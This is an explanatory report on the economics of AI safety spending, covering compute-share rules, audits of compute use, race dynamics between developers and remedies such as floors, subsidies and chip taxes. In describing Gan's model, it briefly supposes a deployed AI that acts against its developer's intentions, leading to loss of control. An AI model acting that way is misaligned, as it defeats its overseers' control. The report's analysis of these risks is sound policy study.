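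Under a fixed share, safety spending also grows with the industry. If development cost doubled to $400 billion a year, a 5 percent rule would double safety spending to $20 billion, even if the chance and size of a catastrophe stayed the same. The increase is reasonable if more development brings more danger, but less so if the extra money only pays for more expensive chips.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes a conditional rule instead. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company would face incentives to move resources towards serving customers or making automated research safer only once it crossed a threshold. The rule would avoid early spending that the optimistic group considers wasteful, but people would have to agree on the thresholds.

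### What a larger share achieves in Gan's model

Gan's 2026 model covers the same 18 months of rapid AI progress as the analysis of risk limits. In the model, a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent. These starting shares are assumptions, although the 5 percent for safety is similar to Anthropic's reported 6 percent of research compute.

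The model works as follows:

1. More compute for capability research speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns. If the developer halves that share, progress slows to about 71 percent of its original pace at any given date and level of capability. Because total compute doubles every six months, the developer still finishes in month 22 instead of month 18.
2. Danger has two sources. A model in use has repeated chances to act against its developer's intentions, so danger builds up with each month at a given level of capability. Training a stronger model also carries a risk of its own, however long it takes. At full speed, each source accounts for half of the danger.
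3. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. With a 5 percent share, researchers learn enough to halve it about every eight months. With 14.8 percent, they need about six months. The gain is modest because half of the learning at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, and the rest grows only with the square root of the safety share.
4. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long development can be delayed, then looks for the division of compute that leaves the least danger.

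If the compute for the extra safety research comes from customers, and they can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18 months, their share of compute can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent. They lose more than a fifth of their compute but a smaller part of its value, because Gan assumes that the last units of compute are worth less to them than the first.

| Policy | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
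|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| One change of shares | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Shares set in twelve stages | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under all three safety policies, and none delays development. The last two do better because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger, three quarters of which comes in the second half of capability development. Early safety research also takes less from customers, because the models they do without are weaker and total compute is smaller. Under the twelve-stage policy, the safety share returns to 5 percent by halfway through capability development.

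A rule that requires the same share every month achieves less than it could. A government could require a high share first and lower it later, but this would be hard to defend in public because the safety share would fall as AI became more dangerous. It would also be a mistake if early safety research did little to help with later models.

These results describe a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. The AI Futures Project gave the 75 percent figure, and a reduction to around 40 percent, "for the sake of example". Its 40 percent referred to a system of risk assessments, but Gan treats it as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be to produce that effect. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well, so the model is not evidence that it does.

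The 14.8 percent share follows from the 11.5 percent limit on customers' losses, a policy setting that Gan chose, so it isn't a recommendation either. If customers could lose three times as much, the safety share could rise to about 31 percent of all compute. That is close to the proposed third, which applies to research budgets instead. With a constant share, the chance of catastrophe would then fall to 40.9 percent, a reduction roughly twice as large as under the 11.5 percent limit.

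People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on how to divide compute, once they have agreed how much service customers should give up. A lower probability scales down the danger at every stage by the same factor, so the best division stays the same. When Gan lowers the full-speed chance of catastrophe from 75 to 25 percent and leaves the productivity of safety research unchanged, the twelve-stage policy reduces the 25 percent to about 14 percent. From 5 percent, the same policy reduces the chance to 2.6 percent. The dispute about probability still affects how much service customers should give up.

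### When customers should pay and when capability research should slow down

Starting from the constant 14.8 percent share, moving another percentage point of compute to safety reduces danger 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Each point taken from capability research delays the final model by about three days. This prolongs the danger from models already in use, but it also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability.

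Customers lose out whether the compute for safety comes from their share or from research, because slower research delays better models. How much this delay matters depends on what happens to the research chips when development is finished. If they can all switch to serving customers immediately, customers' share of compute rises from about 35 to 95 percent, and slower research postpones that gain. In that case, taking compute from customers removes about a third more danger than slowing research does, for the same loss of service.

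However, some chips may be poorly suited to serving customers, and Anthropic has warned investors that it could be left with such equipment if its needs change. If customers could use no more than their original 45 percent of compute after development ends, they would gain much less from finishing sooner, and slowing research would remove about a third more danger for the same loss of service. The best constant policy would then give 40.7 percent of compute to capability research, 14.3 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, with a 54.8 percent chance of catastrophe. The answer changes when customers could use about 64 percent of compute after development ends.

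Changing other assumptions can also reverse the answer. The table shows which source of extra safety compute is cheaper when only one assumption changes.

| Change to the scenario | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research starts with over 64% of compute | Capability research, even if customers could use all the freed chips |
| Capability research starts with under 42% | Customers, even if they could use none of the freed chips |
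| Customers are already giving up over 30% of their services | Capability research, even if customers could use all the freed chips |
| Safety research is under 14% as productive as assumed | Customers, even if they could use none of the freed chips |

Losing one percentage point hardly slows capability research when its share is large. Each further point of compute is worth more to customers when they have already given up a lot. If safety research achieves little, extra time helps less, while people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

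In the model, slowing capability research to pay for safety is better if that research takes more than 64 percent of compute spending, and real developers are close to that threshold. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's Form S-1 implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent would be above the threshold if it were all capability research, but it also includes free users, the company's own use of its models and some safety work, so the true share could be below 64 percent.

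The AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety would take compute only from capability research. Starting from Gan's shares, customers would go from 45 to 70 percent of compute, safety from 5 to 25 percent, and capability research from 50 to 5 percent. By Gan's formula for the speed of progress, development would then take about 33 months instead of 18, which is about three months longer than Gan allows before a rival could catch up.

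A tax could also pay for safety research. Gan notes that Jones ends a paper on safety spending by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund that spending. In the worked case, a tax equal to 1.7 percent of development cost would cover the middle group's best budget, and 7.5 percent would cover the pessimistic group's. A government could give the money to researchers outside the companies, but those researchers would still need access to advanced models and enough compute to study them.

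### Committing to a share before knowing how well safety research works

A government that sets a safety share by law may have to do so before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Gan examines this uncertainty with 13 versions of the model. In some versions, safety research is only a quarter or half as productive as assumed, its results lose value as AI models get stronger, or the danger continues after development ends. In three versions, safety work also makes AI more capable.

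The regulator has to choose one constant division of compute without knowing which of the 13 versions is true. Gan uses the minimax-regret rule, which selects the division whose largest regret across the versions is smallest. Regret is how many percentage points higher the chance of catastrophe is under the chosen division than under the best constant division for the true version.

The rule gives a safety share of 14.5 percent when customers' losses are limited to 11.5 percent and all research chips can serve customers later. In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, none of the other shares Gan tested does better. The largest regret in these ten versions is 0.28 percentage points, even with other limits on customers' losses and with chips that cannot serve customers later.

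A share can have low regret and still leave a high risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the chosen share leaves a 97 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 98 percent at full speed. Regret is small only because every other constant share that customers could afford would have failed too. A government in that position would need a different policy, such as not building the most dangerous systems.

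Safety work can also advance capability, and this capability spillover makes a fixed share much more costly. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. In modeling its 25 percent safety floor, the AI Futures Project assumes that safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as compute spent directly on capability research, so the 25 percent has the same effect on capability as another 5 percent spent on that research. Gan assumes the same ratio.

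In Gan's three versions with spillover, the largest regret from the 14.5 percent share is 5.9 percentage points, mostly because the share spends too little on safety. Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, which makes up for part of the service they lose. A regulator who knew this would move more compute from customers to safety. In the version where spillover is the only change, the fixed share leaves a 58.7 percent chance of catastrophe, while the best share for an informed regulator leaves about 53 percent.

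In the worked case, spillover is a reason to spend less on safety. Suppose each billion dollars of yearly safety spending speeds up AI enough to raise p in the risk formula by a hundredth of its starting value, and the rest of the formula stays the same. For the pessimistic group, spending $10 billion a year would then raise p from 10 to 11 percent. That group's best budget falls from $15 billion to a little under $12 billion a year, and the middle group's falls from $3.5 billion to a little under $3 billion. The worked case includes only the danger from faster development, whereas Gan's model also includes the benefit to customers. People who agree on the amount of spillover could therefore still disagree about whether it justifies a larger or a smaller safety budget.

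In Gan's exercise, learning whether spillover exists would eliminate the 5.9-point regret, while learning only whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. This comparison covers only constant shares. Someone deciding whether to continue development at all would still need to know whether safety research is productive.

### Relabelled research and the publication requirement

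A minimum share gives companies a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. Suppose a developer that divides its compute in Gan's 50, 5 and 45 percent shares has to raise its safety share to 15 percent. It can use less compute to serve customers, slow down its capability research, or rename a fifth of that research. Renaming would let it meet the requirement with almost no change to its work. This may not even be dishonest, since the AI Futures Project expects most research to combine safety and capability work.

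A rule also has to specify whether monitoring counts toward the safety share. In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitoring added 20 percent to the compute for all of a company's work, it would take up a sixth of the company's total compute. The company could then meet a 15 percent safety floor without doing any safety research. Excluding monitoring would prevent this, but the company might then cut back on monitoring to free compute for safety research.

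*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses a similar problem in rules that depend on how much a model cost to develop. It proposes seven principles for accounting standards that are practical, are hard to game, and don't discourage responsible risk management. If safety tests counted towards a limit on compute, for example, a company could stay under the limit by testing less.

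The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the research they count towards the safety floor, which would make it less attractive to relabel capability research as safety research. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with all its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published its work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

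But publication could make the safety research less useful. A company might keep its latest code and methods out of safety experiments so competitors could not copy them. Researchers would then learn less about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions to publication, such as for code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for more exceptions, but the auditors would make sure companies published any advances in capability.

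As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies keep the research private. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety and estimate how much the company could gain by using the results in its best models. The government would adjust the floor based on that estimate. This would protect trade secrets, but auditors would have to make the judgements that publication is meant to avoid. A company could also meet the floor by donating compute to independent safety organisations.

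### Auditing how companies use their compute

Companies do not yet keep the accounts that a compulsory share would require. Anthropic's Form S-1 describes its compute as a single pool that it plans as a whole rather than task by task. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House under which internal teams and independent auditors check the controls on their models. According to Gan, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

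Dean and Larsen proposed a system for producing such accounts in November 2026. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every task that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip hours, the type of chip, who ran the task and, for research, the code and data involved. It also records which tasks AI agents started, and whether the company uses customers' conversations for training.
2. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how much compute is idle. AI systems and people then classify the research according to whether it advances capability.
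3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of the projects that it says do not advance capability.
4. An independent auditor checks the report.

The sample makes large-scale relabelling risky. Dean and Larsen suggest describing 30 projects, with those that use more compute more likely to be chosen. If 10 percent of the compute in this category really went to capability research, a given report would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognise from the company's own description that the project was mislabelled.

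Dean and Larsen pair their invented disclosure, whose main figures appeared earlier, with a second one for a slowdown. Neither describes a real company.

| Use of compute | Invented example without a slowdown | Invented example with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
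| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The figures do not add up to exactly 100 percent. In the second example, most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers and only a little goes to other research. Dean and Larsen mainly propose a cap on capability research, rather than a minimum for safety. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. A company could comply by moving all the freed compute to customers, so a government that wanted more safety research would also need to set a minimum for it.

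Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but they argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than the 5 percent safety floor that the AI Futures Project would start with. An audit of that accuracy could detect a large shift in priorities, but it could not show whether a company was meeting a small minimum. Dean and Larsen also say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

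The penalty for false reporting also matters, because a chief executive who could be held liable for a false figure would have a strong reason to check it. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports into the safety frameworks that a California law requires, then move them as soon as possible to company accounts or another channel with real legal liability. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from them.

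Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors have to verify how a company uses its known compute and make sure that it has no hidden compute. Even without hidden compute, a company could use another developer's models for its research. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data, since either would let work done under the customer floor improve the next model.

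Lifland thinks nearly every proposal to slow AI development needs such accounts of compute use, including rules that do not mention compute shares. If a government delayed only large training runs, researchers could keep improving their methods in smaller experiments, then make a sudden leap when the government approved the next run. Auditors who could see how a company used all its compute could also check whether it obeyed a limit on those experiments.

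Another option is to let companies use only older models, perhaps several months old, for AI research. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on compute for capability research to be about as good as this delay or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a delay has more effect in the long term. Auditors would still need to know what was running on every chip, since a company could evade the delay by using a new model on hidden compute.

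## How competition between developers lowers safety spending

A developer that knew the best safety budget for society would still have reasons to spend less. It pays the whole cost of its safety work, while everyone a catastrophe would have harmed shares the benefit, including its competitors. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and people tend to pay too little for public goods because each can benefit from what the others pay. The developer may also lose its lead, since money and chips that go to safety aren't available for building better models.

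### Two developers and one shared risk

Suppose two developers in the worked case each have $1 trillion to lose in a catastrophe, and the pessimistic group is right that the chance is 10 percent. Each can spend either nothing on safety or $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over the decade. If either causes a catastrophe, both lose their $1 trillion, so both benefit equally from their combined safety spending. The table compares each outcome with the one where neither spends anything. The last column also assumes that a developer that spends alone falls behind and loses $10 billion of profit to its rival.

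| Who spends on safety | Result from the cost and the lower risk | Result if the lead also matters |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Each gains $7.5 billion | Each gains $7.5 billion |
| Only A | A loses $3.5 billion, B gains $16.5 billion | A loses $13.5 billion, B gains $26.5 billion |
| Only B | A gains $16.5 billion, B loses $3.5 billion | A gains $26.5 billion, B loses $13.5 billion |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

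Developer A does better by spending nothing on safety, whatever developer B does. B is in the same position, so neither spends, although both would be better off if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. The value of the lead increases the incentive to leave the spending to the other developer from $9 billion to $19 billion.

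An agreement between the two developers would solve only part of the problem. Together they have $2 trillion at stake, so they would do best to spend a combined $3.5 billion a year on safety. Society has $20 trillion at stake, so its best budget is $15 billion a year. If the middle group is right, the first dollar of safety spending saves the two developers only 20 cents, so they would do best to agree to spend nothing.

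### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race between AI developers. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability one minus that team's safety level.

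If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs a better chance of winning against a greater danger if it does win. In equilibrium, each chooses the safety level

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than one. Here μ is the maximum capability and n is the number of teams. Enmity, e, is zero if a team doesn't mind who wins and one if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

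| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every row, adding teams makes a disaster more likely, and so does giving two teams more information about each other's progress. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety, whereas a team without that information can only guess how close its rival is. Halving the enmity between teams lowers the chance of disaster in the first row from 60 percent to 20 percent.

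Adding teams lowers the chance of disaster, rather than raising it, if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, to leave them worse off. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warned that companies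 might cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile. In the newer model, they can go past that point. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They make it more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number, but can make it safer when there are fewer firms, because each firm can then do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on chips could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms.

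There is a little evidence from real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A laboratory game can show that people react to rivals in this way, but not how much a company would cut from its safety budget.

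### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the parts of this pressure, using the same 18-month scenario as the papers on risk limits and compute shares. Three developers choose how much compute to put into capability research. Each will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle, and for a racing developer it is about 8.3 percent a month. It has three parts:

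- **Impatience** adds 0.25 points, because later profits are worth less.
- **Shared danger** adds 0.5 points, because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- **The contest** for commercial leadership adds 7.5 points. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

If a rule sets the same research share for all three developers, at the level that maximises their joint profit, only the 0.25 points remain. The table shows the results if each developer keeps 5 percent of its compute for safety.

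| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule for the developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If the developers first count all the danger they create, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives triple weight to every gain from speed, including the prize. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the three figures fall to 69, 20 and 44 percent.

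Gan chose the strength of the contest, which nobody observed, so that racing developers would put half their compute into capability research. The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are therefore what impatience and shared danger leave unexplained. The split is better evidence that those two factors can't explain such a fast race than it is of how much real companies value a lead.

In the model, competition can also weaken the effect of a minimum safety requirement. If every developer has to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, moving fast becomes less dangerous, so all three developers raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then 53.6 percent. Gan's formulas would give about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent, so the increase cancels roughly a quarter of the requirement's benefit.

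In that result, the developers leave no compute for customers, which no company that depends on revenue could do. The model allows this because the developers' payoff excludes income from customers during the period. A required minimum of compute for customers, which the AI Futures Project combines with its safety floor, would prevent it.

### Slowing down without a government

A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's scenario, if one of the three developers adopts the research share that the best common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves.

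Rivals may do better if they can watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of losing all future profits. The outcome depends on how great that risk is:

1. If it is low, the firms can't sustain a slower pace, because either would earn more by racing.
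2. If it is intermediate, both racing and a slower pace are equilibria. Each firm holds back because the other would start racing if it didn't.
3. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In the middle range, the firms may race even though both would prefer not to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced. It would gain by slowing down if its rival then did the same. For both to slow down, each has to expect the other to do so and believe that the danger is high enough. Executives who disagree about the risk as widely as the groups in the worked case might not agree on which of the three ranges they are in.

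Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that develops a model internally can build a lead before its rival finds out and reacts. In the middle range of risk, firms can then sustain a slower pace only if the delay is short, and with any delay, racing is an equilibrium even when the risk is high. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information increases the danger. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so they can use information to judge how much safety they can cut, but not to respond to a rival that cheats. Developers release models repeatedly, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setup.

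In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in September that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom" and called for slower progress in capabilities. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check its conduct but doesn't slow it down. Amodei said some forms of coordination in the second step would need government support because they are legally difficult.

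Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support for slowing down together. None has offered to slow down alone. Both facts fit the two-developer example. The financial pressure is also large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and they will have to earn a profit on that spending.

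Critics doubt that the calls will change anything. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic can revise its proposals whenever they become inconvenient. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can fine them heavily. Others suspect that regulation would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these relieve pressure on them, so their support isn't necessarily public-spirited.

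In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps by Anthropic. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September is also voluntary. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in the model.

### Customers who pay for reliable products

Competition can also increase safety spending, because customers avoid products that embarrass them or break the law. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each firm bears the cost of its own accidents and can do extra safety training on the model, while the provider can make the model safer for all of them at once.

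The travel agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer agency takes customers from the others. The provider spends more on safety when it has more client firms, since one improvement benefits them all and it can charge each for it. But it may still spend too little because it shares the gain with its clients. Suppose it keeps half of the gain, clients pay by subscription and also do their own safety training, and the benefit of the provider's safety data grows with the square root of the amount collected. The provider then collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

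Clients notice frequent small accidents, such as toxic or false answers, and can take their business elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect developers to pay for preventing them without any regulation. The same reasoning is a poor guide to catastrophes, which Tsoy excludes, because clients can't judge the risk of a rare disaster from experience and most of its victims would not be clients. Tsoy's main model also has only one provider, so it leaves out the race between providers.

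In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But competition can also delay releases, because firms may wait too long in the hope of learning from a rival's mistakes.

### Comparing the remedies

Liability and insurance increase what a developer stands to lose, while the remedies in the table act more directly on the budget. The amounts apply to the two developers in the worked case if the pessimistic group is right, and they don't include the value of the lead.

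| Remedy | Effect on yearly safety spending | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Common floor | $15 billion, if the law requires $7.5 billion from each | Audits, and a way to stop developers from racing faster in response |
| Subsidy of 95% of safety costs | $15 billion, of which the public pays $14.3 billion | Public money and a strict definition of safety work |
| Tax on AI chips | $15 billion, if it raises 7.5% of development cost and the government spends it all on safety | Capable researchers outside the companies, with access to advanced models |
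| Agreement between developers | $3.5 billion, if they choose what suits them best | Trust, quick detection of cheating and permission under competition law |

The floor can reach the budget that is best for society only because it is compulsory. At $7.5 billion a year each, both developers would be about $27.5 billion worse off over the decade than if neither spent anything, so they would not agree to it. The subsidy has to be so high because each developer stands to lose only a twentieth of what society would. A developer that fears losing its lead would need an even larger subsidy.

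Subsidies for compute are riskier than subsidies for safety work, because a developer can use the chips to improve its system's performance as well as its safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that a very large compute subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind. This result assumes that the prize for winning doesn't depend on how good the winner's system is. A moderate subsidy can make disaster more likely, even if it goes to a somewhat more careful developer, because the others may cut safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results on many numerical cases but did not prove them.

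A chip tax raises money and also changes what developers do. In the same model, raising the price of compute makes identical developers safer only if having more compute for both safety and performance would make them less safe. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. If each 1 percent gain in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 percent, doubling all compute multiplies those odds by about 0.7, so a tax helps. If each 1 percent gain lowers them by only 0.5 percent, doubling compute multiplies them by about 1.2, so a tax does harm unless the government spends the revenue well. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Gan also cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about the risk.

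Spending the revenue on public safety research could also help rivals sustain a slower pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety widens the range of conditions in which they can do so. But Fudenberg and Koh treat the rate of that progress as fixed, so their model doesn't show how much money would be needed to raise it.

Competition law also restricts what developers may agree among themselves. American guidance is to weigh the benefits of joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. Gan thinks this leaves room to treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but doesn't claim that the former would be lawful. Even the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

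A national government can impose a floor or a tax only on developers within its reach. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little to outcompete each other, which would put governments in the same dilemma as developers.
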